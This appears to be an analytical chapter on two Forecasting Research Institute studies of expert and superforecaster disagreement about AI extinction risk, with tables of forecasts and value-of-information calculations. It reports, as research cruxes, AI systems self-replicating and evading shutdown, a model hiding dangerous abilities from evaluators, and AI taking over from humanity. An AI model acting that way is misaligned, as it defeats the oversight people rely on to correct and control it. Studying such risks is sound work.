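The analysis covers only the reasons that people give, or seem to rely on, in public. A guest who fears for a company's share price is unlikely to mention it. Values are especially easy to miss because speakers often take them for granted, and the models had to infer 42.5% of the evaluative premises. *Why They Disagree* defends the finding that values play a small part by noting that the 2023 adversarial collaboration reached a similar conclusion by a very different method. This agreement supports the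 finding, but podcast speakers and study participants may both prefer to present themselves as disagreeing about the facts.

A more basic limit is that the researchers compare optimists with pessimists on the same topic, but never people who fear extinction with people who think job losses matter more. A speaker can be pessimistic about both topics, or optimistic about one and pessimistic about the other, so the results for extinction and jobs describe separate debates rather than the dispute between the two main positions.

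One pair in the data comes close to that dispute. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued that talk of aligning AGI distracts from immediate problems such as job losses. The models classed this as incompatible with Krugman's view that automation is no worse a threat now than in the past, but then found no premises that clashed. Krugman was discussing how many jobs automation was eliminating, while Ng was discussing which problems deserve attention.

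## Two studies that made opponents argue and forecast together

In 2022 and 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran two studies in which people with opposing views of AI explained their forecasts to each other for weeks or months. Ng and Krugman didn't have to answer each other on Fridman's podcast, nor do people who fill in questionnaires have to answer anyone who disagrees. Both studies were mainly about catastrophe, so they are much more relevant to the extinction-risk position than to the economic-substitution one.

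### The 2022 tournament

The first study was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to Bridget Williams, who worked with the institute on the results, it had 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The experts included AI researchers from leading laboratories, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and generalists who study threats to humanity. The tournament's 59 questions covered subjects such as pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and AI. Some came due within about two years and others not until 2100.

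It is hard to reward accurate forecasts of human extinction, because nobody could collect a prize afterwards, so the organisers rewarded other things. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that gave participants a reason to write explanations that would make other people's forecasts more accurate. In *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander explained that participants were also rewarded for correctly forecasting smaller events on the way to a disaster, such as a limited nuclear exchange, and for guessing what other participants would forecast. Guessing other people's forecasts gives participants a reason to think hard about a question that nobody will settle in their lifetime, but it rewards them for matching what others believe, which may be wrong.

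In their final forecasts, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The organisers defined extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000. For a catastrophe in which AI killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. The experts were also more pessimistic about nuclear war and biological threats, but the gap was much wider for AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

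The two sides gave similar forecasts of how well AI would do on three standard tests by 2030. After the tournament, the organisers asked superforecasters to suppose that AGI would exist by 2070. Their median estimate of extinction risk rose from 0.38% to 1%, a third of the experts' figure. The superforecasters' low estimate therefore can't come mainly from thinking that AGI won't be built.

Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, describes a similar result in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The researchers compared the third of participants who were most worried about AI with the third who were least worried, and found that the two groups' medians were far apart on hardly any short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also found experts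 and superforecasters about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had come due by mid-2025, although the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than experts did.

Karger and Rosenberg argue that the stalemate makes more sense if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought than if they were weighing evidence by Bayes' rule. They argue that seeking confirmation carries little risk of embarrassment when the answer is decades away. In support, Karger and colleagues report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and that they overestimated how worried the other participants were.

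The first of these findings could arise without bias, because Ana and Ben would also agree about the next few years and disagree about 2100 if they differed only on whether dangerous AI would wait before acting. The second is harder to explain that way, because what other participants think is a matter of fact. Still, someone who spends most of their time among worried people could misjudge what others think without being biased about AI.

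### Complaints about the tournament

Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, published an account of the tournament that Alexander quotes at length. The organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 questions each and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey thought this divided the efforts at persuasion among too many questions, and would rather have spent the time on a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. McCluskey also did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though each participant saw only a small part of the tournament.

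McCluskey had one success, with a participant who thought it a deep mystery how an AI could ever understand causes. After McCluskey pointed to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the problem seemed solvable. But McCluskey suspected that this participant had several more objections of the same kind that they never discussed.

Alexander similarly complained that many participants had probably not heard the arguments that AI could cause human extinction before, and that even a clever person couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33% and lowered it to 20–25% after reading the results. The equal weight view would have called for a much larger change, since both groups' medians were at or below 3%.

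Both groups also chose whether to take part, which Karger described to 80,000 Hours as another difficulty. The most worried experts may have felt too busy trying to prevent disasters to spend 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters declined because they thought the experts were wrong and preferred to do things like crossword puzzles. If such refusals were common, the tournament understated the gap between experts and superforecasters. Karger also warned against assuming that the truth lies between the two medians. There is little research on whether people can tell a one-in-a-million risk from a 1% risk, so both groups' forecasts could be too high or too low.

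### A smaller study with more time

The institute designed its second study partly to test whether the critics were right. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people who thought AI was unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe and 11 who were worried it might, and had them work on the disagreement for eight weeks. The researchers defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse that keeps the world's population below a million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

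The skeptic group consisted of nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament. They had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1%, and had impressed the researchers or other participants with their reasoning and willingness to collaborate. For the concerned group, the researchers recruited people likely to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. These were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Several also had good public records in short-range forecasting.

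Open Philanthropy paid for the study, and its staff suggested the first candidates for the concerned group. They also recommended reading for the skeptics, including a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders. Most skeptics attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists from Open Philanthropy, DeepMind and a British government research agency. A funder that takes AI risk seriously would presumably choose persuasive advocates, so its influence should have made the skeptics more likely to change their minds and doesn't easily explain why they hardly did. But it may have filled the concerned group with people who already shared colleagues and ideas.

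Most of the discussion took place on a private online forum, where moderators opened threads on the main points of dispute and stepped in when the tone became combative. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The pair summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, usually with a moderator asking follow-up questions. Moderators sat in on about 35 of these calls, each an hour long.

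The researchers asked participants for three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. This was partly because the skeptics had extra reading and sessions, but they also chose to spend longer on their forecasts. The study was therefore a better test of whether skeptics would become worried after hearing the case for concern in depth than of whether concerned participants would become less worried after equal exposure to the skeptics' case.

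### How far the forecasts moved

| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |

The two groups' medians moved slightly towards each other. But the median of a group of 11 is one person's forecast, and the skeptics' mean fell. Five skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and another raised theirs only to correct a typing error, so there is no clear sign that the skeptics as a group became more worried. At the end, the most worried skeptic still gave a lower figure than the least worried member of the concerned group.

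The gap narrowed by a fifth in percentage points, from 24.9 to 19.9, but by only about a twelfth when measured in doublings of the odds. At the start, the median skeptic's odds of catastrophe would have had to double 8.4 times to match the concerned median, and at the end 7.7 times. Karger told 80,000 Hours that ratios matter more to someone who multiplies a risk by the harm it would cause, while percentage points matter more to someone who wants to bring a risk below a fixed level.

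Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the discussions may have contributed little to the change. GPT-4 had come out in March, and governments and the public were starting to pay attention to AI risk. Three of the six gave the policy response as their reason. One of them, who had halved a 60% estimate, mentioned a change in public opinion and a statement by most of the field's leading figures about the danger. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had come to think that AI might take over without causing an existential catastrophe, and one gave no reason.

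There was no comparison group to show how much the discussions mattered. If 11 similar people had given forecasts in April and June without talking to any skeptics, and their forecasts had also fallen by about five points, the news would have been enough to explain the drop. Without such a group, it is also harder to interpret why the skeptics' forecasts barely changed, since the discussions could have raised them while something else lowered them.

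### Whether the two sides understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues organised their results around four possible explanations for the disagreement. The first, from critics, was that the two sides hadn't engaged enough or didn't understand each other's arguments. To test this, the researchers asked everyone at the end of the project for the three best arguments on each side, then compared each group's own arguments with the other group's account of them.

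Each group summarised the other's arguments well. Skeptics argued that many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, that killing everyone is very hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. The concerned group listed all three points when summarising the skeptics' case. Skeptics correctly reported that the concerned group thought alignment was a hard technical problem, progress was unusually fast, and AI companies were under pressure to be careless.

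A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study pointed out an omission that could matter. The concerned group argued that humanity will survive only if many things go right, some of which seem unlikely. The skeptics left this argument out of their version of the concerned group's case. They more often put forward a precautionary argument, that people should prepare for a terrible outcome even if it is improbable. Someone could accept every argument on the skeptics' list and still give catastrophe a 1% chance, which would be much harder after accepting the missing argument. The skeptics may therefore have understood why the other side was worried better than they understood why its probability estimates were so high.

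The researchers also did the comparing themselves, with no independent judge. They didn't ask participants whether the other group had understood them, although some volunteered that it hadn't. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned, six were satisfied with the skeptics and three were not. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against the first explanation "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because although ignorance of the other side's main points can't explain a gap this large, people can repeat an argument correctly without understanding why others find it convincing.

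### Different expectations for the next few years

The second explanation was that the two sides expected different things to happen by 2030. If that were the whole disagreement, their estimates should match once both assumed the same events had happened. The participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, and the participants made forecasts on the most promising ones, including how likely a catastrophe would be if each event occurred.

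Most of the gap remained. For the median pair, even the most helpful question would close only about 5% of it on average. This is consistent with the tournament, where worried and unworried people made similar short-term forecasts. But the researchers asked about one event at a time, so they can't say what would happen if several surprises happened together.

Participants may also have been poor judges of what would change their minds. Members of the concerned group often said particular new policies would barely affect their estimates. Yet within the same two months, a few of them lowered their estimates substantially because politicians were paying more attention to AI.

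### Agreement about powerful AI

The third explanation was that the two sides had different long-term expectations. One participant suggested asking about more outcomes than existential catastrophe alone, and the survey that followed produced the project's most surprising results.

Both groups thought that powerful AI, defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains, would very probably exist by 2100. The skeptics' median probability was 90% and the concerned group's was 88%, even though their estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of more than a hundred. Proving that AI will become very capable would therefore not settle the argument about extinction with skeptics like these, because they already believe it.

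This agreement covers only part of the economic-substitution position, because AI could outperform people by 2100 without doing so soon or taking over their jobs. The median skeptic gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, for example because of its cost or because societies decided against it. The median concerned participant gave 4%. The concerned group also thought an explosion in economic growth far more likely. The two sides apparently disagreed about powerful AI's economic effects as well as about whether it would kill everyone.

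Their estimates of extinction differed most where no human intended it:

| Extinction by 2100 through | Concerned median | Skeptic median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causing it intentionally | 12% | 0.02% | 600 |
| AI causing it unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% | 300 |
| People using AI to cause it | 0.5% | 0.03% | 17 |

The skeptics considered misuse the most likely of the three routes, while the concerned group considered it the least likely. Most of the disagreement is therefore about AI that people can't control. The skeptics were more pessimistic about some lesser harms. They gave a 4% chance that misuse of AI would cause a large fall in human well-being by 2100, twice the concerned group's estimate.

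The two groups still disagreed widely when the question covered near-extinction as well as extinction. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median forecast was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the skeptics. That 32-to-1 ratio is much smaller than the one for existential catastrophe, because many skeptics thought that people in remote places would survive almost anything.

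### Agreement over a thousand years

The researchers also asked about a set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction by any of the three routes, a halving of the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| At least one of these outcomes | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
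| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies that the concerned group put the chance of something very bad at 40%, and the skeptics put it at 30%. (The skeptics' column adds up to more than 100% because each row is the median of separate answers.) Rosenberg and colleagues consider this substantial evidence that the groups disagree less about the long term than about this century.

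The two groups agree less than their totals suggest. The skeptics put most of their probability after 2100. The outcomes probably differ too. The concerned group gave extinction a large share of the risk before 2100, whereas the skeptics' 7.6% for the same period must consist almost entirely of outcomes that leave many or most people alive. The groups can therefore give similar totals and still disagree about whether to act now.

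The groups also disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, with as much power relative to people as people had relative to other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never". Some participants didn't regard such a change as necessarily bad, so these dates aren't forecasts of disaster.

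The skeptics expected AI to outperform people in nearly all cognitive work by 2100 but not to take over from them for another 350 years. To find out why, the researchers looked through the written explanations and called three skeptics. One reason was that the last few per cent of tasks may be essential and very hard to automate, as in self-driving cars. Another was that AI would need physical abilities to control resources, and these may come much later than cognitive ones. These reasons for expecting a slow transfer of power are close to the bottlenecks that economists describe.

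Many skeptics also thought AI would stay more like a tool than an agent, or that people and other AI systems would keep it in check. Others expected humans and AI to merge gradually. Some thought AI might cause civilisation to collapse, but that humanity would recover and then control AI or do without it.

### The argument about goals

Much of the long-range disagreement was about whether a very capable AI would acquire goals that lead it to kill everyone. Skeptics accepted that it might, but saw no good reason to think such goals were much more likely than the many harmless ones. Some added that violence and deception have drawbacks even for a powerful agent. One skeptic, Blake (all names are aliases), pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their homes but have never tried to kill them all.

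The concerned group replied, much as Carlsmith does, that an AI needn't want people dead to kill them all. Some skeptics expected AI to acquire human values because it learns from human data. Stella, in the concerned group, answered that a system can imitate human behaviour without sharing what produces it, just as a person can predict what an animal will do without thinking like one. Such a system might act quite differently in situations its training didn't cover.

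In one forum thread, for example, Blake asked why an AI that could live for ever would hurry to kill everyone within a human lifetime when it could sterilise humanity slowly. A moderator, presenting the other side's case, replied that the expansion of the universe carries resources out of reach every year, and that people might build a rival AI if left alone. Flint, another skeptic, thought the expansion gave the AI a reason to leave the Earth quickly, since nearly all the resources are elsewhere. Blake doubted that a superintelligence would behave "like some digital T-Rex obsessed with resource consumption". The participants answered each other's points thoughtfully, but there was nothing they could have looked up to settle the disagreement.

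### Different starting points

The fourth explanation was that the two sides disagreed about more than AI. Skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that predictions of upheaval usually fail. The concerned group tended to start from the observation that the arrival of humans was often followed by the extinction of less intelligent animals, such as large mammals on most continents. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Skeptics thought it was the claim that humans would die out within decades after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that people would go on living safely beside something much more intelligent than themselves.

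Teshi, a member of the concerned group, pointed out that skeptics multiply the probabilities of the steps to extinction, while people in the concerned group multiply those of the steps to survival. With five independent steps that each have a 50% chance, the first method gives about a 3% chance of extinction and the second gives about 97%. Two people could therefore assign the same probability to every step and reach very different forecasts because they listed different steps.

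Rosenberg and colleagues also report that the concerned group put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments, while skeptics preferred evidence from comparable past events. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disputed whether this is a difference in worldview. One commented that nobody knows whether the concerned group reasons this way about everything or only about AI, and that if it is only about AI, they may be making a special exception for an idea they are attached to. Another suggested that the concerned group had to rely on theory because no machine has ever threatened humanity's existence. Skeptics can point to that record, but anyone who predicts a break with it needs a theory of why it will happen.

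A third reader accepted this explanation but didn't think it helped the concerned group, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever people's reasons for making them. This reader also thought that superforecasters had little to lose by moving from 0.1% to 2%, whereas people who work on AI safety would lose the belief that their work may save the world. If the argument couldn't persuade people with good forecasting records and little at stake, that is some evidence against it, but only if the superforecasters' short-range skill carries over to questions about 2100.

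The study can't settle these questions, because all its forecasts were about AI or closely related topics. Researchers could give the same people unrelated problems, some with a good theory and few precedents and others with many precedents and no theory, and check whether each group follows theory or precedent. They could also measure personality. The skeptics met deadlines more often and answered e-mails more fully, which led Rosenberg and colleagues to wonder whether they were more conscientious, but nobody tested this.

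### The people between and outside the two groups

The researchers chose participants who disagreed strongly, which helps identify the sources of disagreement but leaves out a large part of expert opinion. The median AI expert in the 2022 tournament, who gave extinction a 3% chance, was too worried for the skeptic group and probably not worried enough for the concerned group. People in that middle range may change their minds more easily, since many have less of a public position to defend. A study that included them might have found that opinions shifted more.

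The sorting also affects what we can learn from the study about the two main positions, because the researchers grouped people by how likely they thought a catastrophe was, not by their views on automation. The skeptics expected very capable AI this century, doubted that it would transform the economy quickly, and thought that people would probably keep it under control. Apart from their confidence in AI's eventual abilities, they were closer to the normal-technology position than to the economic-substitution position. People who think like Mollick or the founders of Mechanize had no group of their own. To study their dispute with the extinction-risk position, researchers would have to recruit people like Ana and Ben, who make the same forecast about work but disagree about human survival.

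The skeptics generally did not regard extinction as a distraction either, and many found their own low estimates alarming. One called a 1% risk "a high risk". Another wrote that governments should respond to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as they would to a 25% chance, because both are far too high.

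## Measuring which future events would narrow the gap

An event in the next few years might bring together the forecasts of people who disagree about 2100. To look for such events, Rosenberg and colleagues had both groups in the 2023 collaboration forecast 37 possible cruxes, all but one with a deadline of 2030. They scored each crux by how far its answer should move people's estimates of an AI-caused existential catastrophe. Nobody scored how the answers would move forecasts about human work, although two of the questions were about economic growth.

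For each question, participants gave the chance of the event, P(C), and the chance of catastrophe if it happened, P(U|C). Together with their overall estimate of catastrophe, P(U), these numbers fix the chance of catastrophe if the event doesn't happen:

P(U|not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U|C)] ÷ [1 − P(C)].

### What one person would learn

The value of information is how much one person expects to change their forecast on learning the answer to a question. The version in the study uses a common way of marking forecasts, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Value of information (VOI) is the average improvement in that mark which a forecaster expects from knowing the answer:

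VOI = P(C) × D[P(U|C), P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U|not C), P(U)],

where D[p, q] = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)). D is the expected cost of still forecasting q when p is the better estimate, and the logarithms are to base 10.

In the study's example, Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She also gives a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her estimate of catastrophe would rise to 28% if that happened and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. The move to 28% has a value of about 0.0080, and the move to 15.7% has a value of about 0.0027. Weighting these values by the chance of each outcome, 35% and 65%, gives a value of information (VOI) of about 0.0045.

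That number is hard to interpret by itself, so Rosenberg and colleagues compare it with the value of a perfect question, one whose answer would establish for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, a perfect question is worth 0.217. Alice's question is worth 2.1% of that, about as much as the concerned group's best questions with a 2030 deadline.

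The comparison also corrects a bias in the raw scores. The researchers chose logarithms partly because they often consider a move from 0.1% to 0.2% more significant than one from 15% to 18%, but the formula still gives the second move nearly nine times the weight of the first. When each score is expressed as a share of a perfect question's score, the first move counts about six times as much as the second.

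The value of information also depends on how likely the event is. The skeptics' median estimate of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first. But they gave this only a 0.25% chance, so they didn't expect to learn much from the question. That makes it a poor crux, though the disasters are still worth watching for.

### What would bring two people together

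The value of discrimination is how much the gap between two people is expected to shrink or grow once a question is answered. To measure the gap, the researchers add the cost to Alice of holding her own forecast if Bob is right to the cost to Bob of holding his if Alice is right. The sum simplifies to

G(a, b) = (a − b) × log(odds of a ÷ odds of b),

where a and b are the two forecasts. It therefore combines the distance between them in percentage points with the ratio of their odds. Value of discrimination (VOD) is the present gap minus the expected one:

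VOD = G now − [w × G if the event happens + (1 − w) × G if it doesn't].

The weight w is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the event, calculated by taking the geometric mean of their odds. An event with a positive VOD is a convergent crux, and one with a negative VOD is a divergent crux.

The best convergent crux was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside a controlled setting. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests whether advanced AI systems could cause catastrophes. For this question, the pair with the median VOD was Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a member of the concerned group.

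| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the finding by 2030 | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of catastrophe after the finding | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe without the finding | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The compromise chance of the finding is 22.2%. Measured by subtraction, the expected gap is 22.2% × 30.3 + 77.8% × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, which is 4.6% less than the present gap of 22.7. On the logarithmic measure, the gap falls from 0.493 to 0.466, a reduction of 5.35%, the figure Rosenberg and colleagues report. They also put the expected gap at 21.48 points, apparently by taking 5.35% off 22.7.

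If evaluators find these abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. The gap between them would be expected to narrow only if 2030 arrives without the finding, because Yael would then become less worried. Other skeptics would react more strongly to the finding than Blake, and the group's median estimate would rise tenfold to 1%, but the median skeptic gave the finding only a 1% chance.

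Expecting any narrowing at all is odd, because people who reason consistently can't expect their own forecast to rise or fall on average. If they did, they should already have changed it. The average gap after 2030 will still be 22.7 points by Yael's odds, but 20.9 by Blake's, because Blake thinks Yael is too confident that evaluators will find these abilities. The 5.35% comes from a compromise probability that neither of them holds.

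This explains most of the results for the two groups. The skeptics' estimates seldom move far in percentage points, so the gap depends mainly on what the concerned group learns. When skeptics consider an event less likely than the concerned group does, the question tends to be convergent if the event would alarm the concerned group and divergent if it would reassure them. For example, every member of the concerned group who expected an effect would worry less if the United States adopted at least four of twelve proposed AI policies by 2030. The concerned group's median forecast for this was 65%, and the skeptics' was 15%. If the skeptics are right and fewer than four are adopted, the concerned group will worry more and the two sides will move further apart.

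The table gives group medians for some of the questions. The information columns show how informative each question is as a share of a perfect question. The last column shows how much the gap is expected to shrink for the median pair, and a negative value means it is expected to grow.

| Event | Chance: concerned | Chance: skeptics | Information: concerned | Information: skeptics | Reduction in gap |
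|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% | 5.35% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0.00% | 2.11% |
| Median superforecaster puts extinction risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% | 0.57% |
| US growth averages at least 4% from 2023 to 2030 | 25% | 10% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.09% |
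| World output grows more than 15% in a year by 2070 | 43% | 2% | 8.93% | 0.02% | −5.34% |
| US adopts at least four of twelve AI policies | 65% | 15% | 0.40% | 0.01% | −7.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0.00% | −10.33% |

### Disagreement about the best crux

The evaluators' finding was the strongest convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, counting two versions of the question together. For some pairs, learning the answer would narrow the disagreement much more than it would for Blake and Yael. Riley, in the concerned group, gave the finding a 55% chance and Flint, a skeptic, gave it 1%, so the answer is expected to remove 23% of their disagreement. It would make no difference for many other pairs and would move a few further apart.

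People in the same group also interpreted the finding differently. Kim, a skeptic, would raise their estimate from 0.02% to 5%, because even if most AI were safe, one mistake might release a self-copying system that nobody could track down. Ume, in the concerned group, would lower theirs from 60% to 3%. Ume argued that a system powerful enough to pass such a test would be foolish to reveal its abilities if it intended harm, so a system that revealed them would probably be safe. Others in the concerned group thought the finding would mean less time to prepare but might also provoke a useful political response, and some weren't sure which effect mattered more.

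Blake's small reaction had more to do with the wording. Evaluators might push a model into behaving this way under test conditions, and Blake would be more impressed if a model did it unprompted in the real world. Eve, another skeptic, thought safety organisations had strong incentives to conclude that a model had met the criteria. So when the finding comes, people like Blake and Kim may first have to argue about whether it was the event they had in mind.

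The same difficulty affected questions about instrumental convergence, which both groups considered important to the risk. The median member of each group would learn nothing from at least four peer-reviewed examples of it by 2030. In the concerned group, Ume thought such examples would be easy to produce, and Wesley thought everything depended on who judged them. A question can score low because it is a poor test of an important idea.

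### What economic growth would settle

The median member of each group would not change their estimate of the probability of catastrophe if the American economy grew by an average of 4% a year or more from 2023 to 2030, though many people would take such growth as a sign that AI was transforming work. More than half of each group considered the question irrelevant. Some thought growth had no clear connection with the danger, and others pointed out that the economy had grown that fast during the internet boom of the late 1990s. One participant thought faster growth could be good news, because AI would have to be reasonably well aligned to be so useful, or bad news, because it would have to be very capable.

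The participants spent no more than ten minutes on this question, so their answers may be rough. But they spent about an hour on transformative growth, meaning a year by 2070 in which world output is more than 15% above its previous peak, and their answers showed the same uncertainty on a larger scale. The concerned group's estimates of its probability ranged from 15% to 75%, and the skeptics' from 0.1% to 11.2%. If it happened, 10 of the 22 participants would raise their estimate of catastrophe, 8 would lower it and 4 would leave it unchanged. Within the concerned group, 5 would raise their estimate and 6 would lower it.

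Vincent, in the concerned group, thought that economically useful AI and AI capable of destroying the world have a lot in common, so extreme growth would show that the first kind existed and make the second more likely. Hank, a skeptic, suggested that if the whole world came to rely on the same AI technology, society might become more vulnerable to that technology failing.

Stella, also in the concerned group, reasoned almost the opposite way. The question's rules excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so the growth could only count if people had learned to control extremely capable systems. A later system might still escape, but only if the methods that worked on earlier systems failed and those systems were unable to help. Xander argued more simply that a year of such growth would mean AGI existed and hadn't killed everyone yet.

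Flint was one of the four who saw no effect. He expected any extinction to come from severe misalignment and couldn't see how growth was related to that, though he was open to suggestions.

The disagreement can be stark between people who are both worried:

| | Vincent | Stella |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of transformative growth by 2070 | 35% | 52% |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 30% | 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe if growth happens | 60% | 1% |
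| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 13.9% | 19.8% |

An economic boom would put the two 59 points apart. Without one, Stella would be the more worried. Answers like Stella's help explain why the question divides the two groups. Most skeptics think transformative growth is very unlikely. If they are right, people who reason like Stella will lose a reason for hope and move further from the skeptics.

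So a boom could prove much of the economic-substitution position right and leave people disagreeing more about extinction. Ana and Ben, who both give an 80% chance that AI will do most of today's paid tasks by some date, would face a similar problem if they could find out today whether this will happen and both thought extinction could only follow it. If the answer is yes, Ana's chance of extinction rises from 20% to 25% and Ben's from 0.5% to about 0.6%. If it is no, both fall to zero. This is an excellent question for Ana, worth about 10% of a perfect one, but the average gap afterwards is 80% × 24.4 points, or 19.5 points, the same as now. Neither can expect the answer to bring them closer, because they already agree about how likely automation is.

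Two people who disagree as Vincent and Stella do would do better to ask what they could learn from automation about human control of AI. They could try to agree, before any economic boom arrives, on what would show that people were really directing the AI systems behind it.

### Whose minds would have to change

For each group, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people whose judgment it trusted would change their minds. The skeptics' question was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. If so, the median skeptic's estimate would rise to 1%. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would say that their estimates had halved. If so, that group's median estimate would fall to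 6%.

Each group cared much less about the other's authorities. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers wouldn't change their views at all. Gus, a skeptic, said these researchers "seem to think very differently to me", and that he would want to know why they had changed their minds. The concerned group would pay some attention to the superforecasters, but for them the question about superforecasters was worth only 0.43% as much as a perfect question.

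The question about alignment researchers was also the most divergent crux with a 2030 deadline. In the median pair, Riley put the chance of catastrophe at 30% and Claire, a skeptic, put it at 0.0000001%. Riley's estimate would fall to 15% if the researchers became less worried and rise to 33.8% if they didn't, while Claire's would not change. Riley gave the researchers a 20% chance of becoming less worried, and Claire gave them 1%. Under a compromise between those two probabilities, Riley's estimate would probably rise, so the expected gap grows from 30 points to about 33.

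Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that participants meant only to copy their colleagues. They think participants more likely took a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of new and surprising evidence. That is a sensible inference, but the study can't distinguish it from deference or loyalty. A question about trusted authorities also gives little help to someone trying to persuade the other side, because it doesn't identify the evidence that would persuade those authorities.

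Apart from this shared reliance on their own experts, the groups had no top cruxes in common. The concerned group mostly wanted to know about alignment. Both groups gave a 5% chance that experts chosen by the concerned group would accept a theoretical solution to the alignment problem by 2030. If that happened, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall from 25% to 2%, and the median skeptic's wouldn't change. Skeptics were more interested in whether technology capable of killing everyone was coming, and in real cases of AI seeking power, such as an AI system swinging an election on its own initiative. Research that answered one group's main doubts could therefore leave the other group's forecasts unchanged.

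### Why the scores are so small

A person's present forecast should equal the average of their possible future forecasts, weighted by likelihood. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can therefore expect at most a 10% chance of later going above 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already contributes 0.1% to the average, even if every other possible forecast is zero. So the skeptics' modest expectations about changing their minds partly result from their low starting point and don't prove that they are stubborn.

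One skeptic ran into this limit on a call during the project. The skeptic guessed that there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, and that the change would almost certainly be upwards. They then thought their current forecast might be too low, and multiplied it by ten. Asking people how they expect to change their minds can therefore change their minds, without any new evidence about AI.

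A perfect question is about 70 times as valuable to someone who puts the risk at 25% as to someone who puts it at 0.1%, so the researchers also measured the value of each participant's best question as a share of a perfect question's value. The median was 5.3% in the concerned group and 9.5% among skeptics. On this measure, skeptics had at least as much to learn as the concerned group, relative to their uncertainty.

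Rosenberg and colleagues suggest other reasons for the low scores. Events before 2030 may reveal too little about 2100, or the participants may have missed the best questions. A dispute this large would also be surprising if one likely event would settle most of it, unless the two sides strongly disagreed about whether that event would happen.

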